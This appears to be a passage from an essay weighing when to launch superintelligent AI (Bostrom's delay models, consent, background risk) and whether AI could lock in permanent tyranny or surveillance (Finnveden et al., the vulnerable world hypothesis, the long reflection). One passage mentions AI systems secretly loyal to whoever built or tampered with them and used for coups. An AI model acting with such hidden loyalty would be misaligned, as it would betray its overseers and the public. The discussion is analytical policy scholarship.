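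Discounting usually lengthens the best delay. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises it from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people lose more by waiting, and the best delay returns to zero. Bostrom then allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. This raises the best delay to 4.4 years. For this starting risk and rate of progress, the best delay therefore ranges from zero to about three decades, depending on how people feel about risk and time.

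The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The average length of life in the model is right, but too many of the deaths come early, because most people die old.

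This greatly changes the shorter delays. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the table gives a delay of 8 months, which leaves a 19% risk at launch. If the death rate is 0.9%, which allows for people getting older while they wait, the same formula gives a delay of nearly ten years, and the risk at launch falls to 7%.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If a year of work would cut the same 20% risk by 2 points, a woman of 85 with a 10% chance of dying within the year loses far more by waiting than she gains, while a healthy man of 20 loses almost nothing. Bostrom concludes that old, ill or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should hurry more. An old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people would also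 like to save their parents and grandparents.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Researchers will probably learn the most about the safety of a superintelligent system once they have one to test. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the years before such a system is ready from any pause between finishing it and releasing it.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk starts at 50% and the system takes five years to build. Safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk in each of those years, leaving about 39% when the system is ready. Researchers then cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, after which progress slows again. The best time to release the system is after this 1.3-year pause, when the risk is 20%. If the developers could skip the five years of building, the best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3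 years, even though the risk at release would be 26%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it.

The advice to berth slowly seems sound as long as researchers learn much faster from the finished system. The advice to hurry into harbour is weaker because it relies on the inflated death rate. At a realistic rate, about 4% of people would die during the five extra years. Skipping those years adds 6 percentage points to the risk of killing everyone, so in this example hurrying would cause more expected deaths than it prevented.

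How long people should wait also depends on what else changes in the meantime. Bostrom thinks AI just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. Better medicine would be a reason to lengthen it. If doctors learned to slow ageing by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. Developers could also improve on a fixed release date by releasing the system early if it keeps passing safety tests and holding it back if it keeps failing.

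Real pauses can also go wrong. If governments impose one too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one that they need more. Work may move to secret military projects or to countries that care less about safety. Chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends and the transition is more violent than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, much as some AI companies did in 2026, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. He puts the leader's advantage at a few months, so the pause can't last long.

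### Would people take the bet?

Bostrom's limit of 97% alarmed many of the people who discussed his paper online. One of them pointed to a footnote saying that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so this launch is also worthwhile under the first model. Nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet the paper's gamble, a 97% chance of killing everyone, looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about later generations, because it would probably leave no survivors.

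Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. This has some merit, since most of us distinguish a surgeon who loses a patient from one who kills a patient for her organs. But the comparison is imperfect, because the patient who died in surgery had agreed to the operation.

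Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that many people would give it. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

Surveys suggest that most people don't value 1,400 years as highly as the model assumes. Even when offered an imaginary pill for eternal youth, the median person in the nine-country study by Hornsey and colleagues wanted to live to 120. For a 30-year-old, that means 90 more years instead of 40, which would lower the limit from 97% to 56%. That is still far above anything Häggström expects people to accept, so they must also object to something besides the length of life on offer, such as the end of humanity or somebody else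 deciding for them, both of which the model leaves out. The respondents' answers about lifespan were far from settled, though.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy retreat, since he can argue for speed and, if challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did say in the online discussion that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though he thought it might be part of a more plausible one. Exploring the implications of a view one doesn't fully endorse is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But the surgery comparison appears in the first lines of the paper, and a hurried politician could easily remember it and forget the assumption behind it.

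Another reader said that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, including "to live in a world which they understand". Bostrom answered that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by making people cleverer, and that most devices and institutions are already black boxes to the people who use them. He is right that few of us could explain how a telephone works, but we know what ours will do when we press a button and roughly what it will cost next year. A handloom weaver in 1820 could have understood a power loom by watching one for an afternoon, but he no longer knew what his own skill would be worth, and a clear explanation of the machine would not have told him. People may want a predictable world more than an intelligible one, and a slower transition could make the world more predictable for them even if AI were an excellent teacher.

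### Counting people who don't exist yet

If earlier generations had followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model, they would have risked everyone's future for any fair chance of a much longer life for themselves, and we might not be here. The best delay grows quickly once people care even a little about future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

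On the impersonal view, future people count as much as anyone else. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay prevents a great many of them. He still concluded that people should make the technology as safe as possible rather than hurry, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and a delay only a small fraction. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, which would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

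The cost of delay depends on whether we take a person-affecting or an impersonal view. A 200-year delay that halved the risk would greatly benefit future generations, but everyone now alive would die before it ended. Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about whose lives count.

Even on the impersonal view, people can wait too long to launch AGI, because something else may destroy civilisation first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk from the launch itself. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success, in relative terms, by no more than the yearly background risk. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best delay is 29 years and the AI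 risk at launch is 0.9%. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, the best delay is 14 years and the AI risk at launch is 4.5%.

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Worryingly, the model also implies that selfish developers should accept larger risks than humanity should. Better safety methods might then lead them to launch sooner instead of making everyone safer.

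### When standing still is dangerous

How much delay is acceptable therefore depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) base *Existential Risk and Growth* on the premise that some technology capable of ending civilisation already exists. If so, a society that stops inventing keeps its present dangers and never finds a remedy for them. Many economists comparing the benefits of growth with its risks have instead assumed that an economy that stops growing is perfectly safe.

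Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has entered a dangerous stage, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, and will leave it after a certain amount of further progress. If that takes 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is under 10%. If progress stops, the world stays in the dangerous stage, and the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years is 86%.

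Faster progress might also make each year more dangerous. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk, to 0.4%, the total risk is still 18%. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total rises to 33%. As with the backlog of unsolved problems, speed is harmful on balance only if it raises the yearly risk more than proportionally.

That condition matters most for what the paper calls transition risk, which comes from trying something new. State risk, by contrast, lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous state. The first launch of a superintelligence is a transition risk. Faster growth that merely brings the launch forward leaves the total risk the same, but if hurried experiments are disproportionately dangerous, growth can be too fast. The paper adds, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate of growth is still above zero whenever there is any state risk.

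Growth may also reduce risk by making people willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have is worth more. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income and life at bare subsistence has no value, then for the same small reduction in their risk of dying, someone with 100 times the subsistence income would give up about twice as large a share of their income as someone with 10 times. Risk might therefore rise at first as technology advances and then fall as rich societies spend more on preventing disasters.

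In the original 2020 version of his paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", with weapons that could destroy us but not yet enough wealth to make us careful. If so, even a short stagnation could shorten humanity's future. He also found that if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research yields less and less, a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable, however fast or slowly the economy grows.

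Carl Shulman objected, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by all of humanity. A country that holds back a dangerous technology makes the whole sacrifice itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. If it has 4% of the world's people, it gets about 4% of the benefit, so it may do very little however rich it becomes. Competing AI companies are in much the same position. Greater wealth makes the world safer, as it does in the model, only if the rivals can agree to hold back, and a hurried race leaves less time to reach an agreement.

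The argument also doesn't settle how fast AI in particular should go. In a version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) claim that a "sector-neutral acceleration", meaning one that speeds up every kind of technology alike, lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. That claim doesn't cover a government that slows the most dangerous AI systems while vaccines, computer security and safety research go ahead at full speed. Such a policy would reduce safety only to the extent that those AI systems would have removed dangers that nobody could remove without them. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds at most about one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and it makes the world safer as long as ten years of work lowers the risk from AI by more than the delay adds.

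## Can an orderly future become a trap?

Governments may need powers to slow a dangerous technology, and those powers may outlast the danger. A world can be calm because people fix what goes wrong or because nobody can change anything. No tyranny has yet lasted long enough to count as locked in, but advanced AI could remove most of the weaknesses that brought earlier ones down.

### Why tyrannies have ended

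The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life, have been short-lived by nature or by luck. In a passage that Econlib (2005) quotes, he notes that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell in war after less than thirteen years, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan thinks succession is the key to a regime's survival, because future leaders have to keep the founders' faith, which is hard when they can see people living better in freer countries.

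A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that one will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (80,000 Hours, 2024), Stephen Clare uses a very simplified calculation to put the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1%, and both figures are close to guesses.

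Suppose a regime has a 1% chance each year of ending because its leader dies, and a 1% chance each of ending through revolt, foreign pressure or a disruptive invention. Its total risk is about 4% a year, so it lasts 25 years on average. If its leader never died, it would last about 33 years on average. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut its total risk to about 0.07% a year, which would require nearly eliminating all four threats.

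### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could deal with nearly all of them. They use "AGI" to mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

Succession is the simplest problem to solve, because software doesn't age and a regime can keep copies in many places. Solving it may matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. But most dictators have no ideology to hand down, so that average may not apply to the regimes Caplan discusses, which had one.

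A regime must also preserve its goals. Later generations can't learn from a written constitution what its founders would have thought about a problem they never imagined. With AGI, the founders could store a mind that understands their aims, restart it in its original state whenever a hard case comes up, and ask it to rule. Keeping several copies and comparing them protects the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million.

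A copied mind can still change its views as it learns, so the regime could brief several restarted copies differently and compare their rulings. If they kept disagreeing about a question, the regime could ban its study. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and invention so that no new idea or technology could unsettle its values. The option of complete stagnation makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

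Earlier rulers also needed people to enforce their orders. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces didn't shoot. AI forces that shared the regime's goals would not hesitate. Strikes would fail too, since AI could run the power stations and farms.

Surveillance would become cheap. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, having an AI watch one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would drop to $100 a year in 12 to 38 years, though chips are approaching physical limits. A regime this strong might not need to watch most people, because it may only have to stop rivals from building terrible weapons or leaving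 for other planets.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, but say little about whether it is likely. The regime they describe begins with uncontested economic and military dominance, which it might get if most great powers agreed to set it up. It also needs AI that reliably does what its makers want, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure whether hackers could bring down such a centralised system.

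Lock-in could also happen without agreement among the great powers. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, describes coups in which AI systems are secretly loyal to whoever built or tampered with them. Or lock-in could happen gradually, with a government making itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, without anyone choosing permanence. Fear of eventful times could be the motive. If AI made power shift as often in a year as it now does in a generation, leaders might want a far more rigid order just to live out their lives safely.

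### Safety through surveillance

The best reason for giving a government such powers is that the alternative might be worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and technologies can't be uninvented. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have banned all three materials, and a few people in every country would have set off bombs.

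Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

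If it is true, lasting safety might require very effective policing to stop individuals, and a global authority to stop states that had strong reasons to strike first or to ignore a dangerous laboratory. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings as they come in and refers anything suspicious to an officer. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

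The system would have to exist before anybody needed it, since a black ball might come with only days of warning. Governments could build it and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it fully on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, though this helps only while they stay independent.

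Bostrom doesn't say whether the world should do any of this. He deliberately leaves most of the arguments against it out of his paper, and he warns that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He said on Clearer Thinking that he chose the name "freedom tag" to sound Orwellian. He instinctively sided with "the punks" who defy the state, but on reflection he didn't know what would make the future go best. He added that villagers have always known a great deal about one another without living in a totalitarian nightmare. But villagers also know a great deal about the headman and can usually move to another village, while people under a worldwide system might know little about their rulers and have nowhere else to go.

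Critics question how many people would use a black ball. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument requires only a few, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 of them, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would accept imprisoning innocent people at that ratio after a few cities had been destroyed. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

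Bostrom's threshold also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Caplan fears that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes will make a worse one possible. Suppose that worldwide surveillance removed a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 15% of humanity, but added a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who considers only people now alive might accept this exchange. Someone who also considers everyone who will live in the next ten thousand years would probably refuse it, because people could rebuild after the disaster but could never end the tyranny. The exchange looks much better if the disaster would kill everyone.

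Narrower measures would avoid much of this dilemma. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else owned the machines that make it. This would protect against only some biological weapons, but a government that abused the system would control some laboratories rather than every household.

### A long wait before the stars

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a gentler use for lasting security, which they call the "long reflection". Once people had made existential risk very low, they would put off irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems, until they had worked out what is valuable. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes MacAskill imagining a society far more intelligent than ours that spends tens of thousands of years without moving to the stars. Ord suggested centuries or more,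 and MacAskill once mentioned a million years. On the impersonal view, even a long delay would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the future.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, replied that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that nobody could afford to undo. Nobody voted to build cities around cars, but rebuilding them would now cost a fortune. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent a nuclear war. Hanson thinks this would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

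To illustrate his worry about vetoes, suppose that twenty blocs must all agree to end the reflection, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is only 12%. The founders could reverse the default, so that the reflection ended after fifty years unless all twenty blocs voted to renew it. But if each bloc had a 90% chance of voting to renew it, the reflection would have an 88% chance of ending then, perhaps before anyone had learned much.

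Some defenders answer that Hanson has attacked an unnecessarily strict version of the long reflection. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another comment replies that these differ in how much effort reversal would take, and that if we ignore effort, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. That is a fair point about cities, but less so about starships, which nobody could call back once they had a long enough lead. A government could also enforce a ban on leaving the solar system by watching launch sites, which is much less intrusive than watching everyone's choices.

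Part of the disagreement is about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of software copies of human brains, most of which work very hard for a bare living. Several people in the discussion consider that world worse than an overlong reflection. Hanson says that world contains a great deal he values, and that he would prefer it to a reflection that never ended.

*For A Deep Reflection* defends the more modest idea of waiting for better decision-makers before making decisions that will affect billions of years. But a government that forbids everyone else to act in the meantime has already made such a decision.

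MacAskill has since put less emphasis on waiting. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, he argues that survival may be the smaller part of the problem. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would then achieve only a tenth of the best possible value. Making survival certain would add 2% of that value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. He also thinks a comfortable, peaceful society could easily miss most of that value through a moral mistake it never noticed, for example about how to treat digital minds.

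He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which people are likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a school-leaver who doesn't know what career she wants can still stay healthy and out of debt. Such a society would keep the risk of catastrophe low, spread power widely, protect many different outlooks and debate well. Growth and experiment could continue. Viatopia avoids much of Hanson's objection because it doesn't try to stop ordinary change, but part of the problem remains because someone must still stop the first group that tries to seize control of everything.

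### Order in the rules or in the outcomes

The difference between viatopia and a frozen world is which parts of life are fixed. Order in outcomes means an authority decides how things should turn out, such as what schools teach or which trades survive, and prevents anything else. Order in rules means people know how they may act, how courts will settle their disputes and how they can change the law, while the results stay open. Mill's stationary state had this second kind of order, except that it also limited wealth and population.

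The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for leaving outcomes open. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recommended "piecemeal" reform, which attacks the worst evils one at a time. If a new unemployment insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and people can see what caused it. Someone who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint changes so much at once that nobody can tell which part went wrong, and he has to silence complaints to finish. Popper also pointed out that such a plan takes longer than a lifetime, so its author depends on successors who may want something else. An AI that preserved the author's goals would remove this obstacle.

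The American writer Virginia Postrel made a similar distinction in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Supporters of "stasis" include both people who want to restore the past and technocrats who want to plan the future. Supporters of "dynamism" want a few general rules under which people can experiment, criticise and copy what works. She expects surprises and many failures, but each failure does limited damage, as when one restaurant in a city closes.

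A society can learn by trial and error only if someone survives the errors. An engineered plague might leave no survivors, so even a dynamic society has to forbid a few things in advance. Stopping every risky experiment would also be dangerous, because a world that stops changing keeps the hazards it already has.

Good rules don't guarantee good results, either. Democratic Sweden sterilised some 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure. The Swedes could correct the policy without a revolution, but their parliament took forty years to change the law and didn't agree to pay compensation until 1999.

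Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Deciding what counts as voting is difficult. If the American founders had told an incorruptible machine to preserve elections as they understood them, most women and nearly all Black people might still be unable to vote. But if a majority can change every rule, it can also abolish elections. Germany's constitution puts a few principles, including human dignity and democracy, beyond amendment and lets two-thirds majorities change most of the rest. That seems a sensible compromise, partly because human judges interpret the constitution and can change their minds.

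### Two quiet worlds

Imagine two worlds in 2150, Ash and Birch. Neither has had a war for eighty years. In both, incomes rise slowly, crime is rare, AI does most of the policing, and one party has governed for sixty years. A visitor would find clean streets and unhurried people in either world.

In Ash, the governing party usually wins about 55% of the vote, and its opponents run four of the twenty regions. One region banned AI teachers, then brought them back after its children fell behind. Another shortened the working week, and six regions copied it. The AI police's powers expire every ten years unless parliament renews them, and a court has twice ordered the police to delete their records.

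In Birch, an AI system interprets the founders' charter and rejects any proposal that conflicts with it. People can complain about bus timetables, and the government quickly fixes them. Every region has the same schools. There are no political prisoners, because nobody can organise anything the government would punish. Most people say they are satisfied, and they may mean it.

To tell these worlds apart, an investigator should look for decisions that the government was forced to reverse and experiments that failed in public. She should ask whether critics control any money, newspapers or local councils, whether people can leave, and whether anyone outside the government can switch off the enforcement system. She should also ask whether that system has ever ruled against its owners. She couldn't distinguish the worlds by their crime figures, prison numbers or satisfaction surveys.

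Signs like these would have distinguished Sweden's government from Mexico's in 1975. One party had led Sweden for 43 years, apart from a few months in 1936, and another had ruled Mexico for 46. Both governments looked settled to many outsiders, even though Mexico's army had killed student protesters in 1968. In Sweden, opposition parties ran many local councils and had the support of most large newspapers. In Mexico, the ruling party held every state governorship, and a state company controlled the supply of newsprint. In 1976 the Swedish party lost an election and left office, while the Mexican party's presidential candidate was the only one on the ballot.

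Rulers can fake some of these signs. Mexico's ruling party tolerated small, friendly opposition parties that made its elections look more competitive than they were. An election defeat is harder to fake, and the party didn't lose the presidency until 2000, after an independent body had started running elections. In 1975, Sweden's government was easier to remove than Mexico's, but Mexico's wasn't permanent, because it still depended on officials, soldiers and voters who could change their minds.
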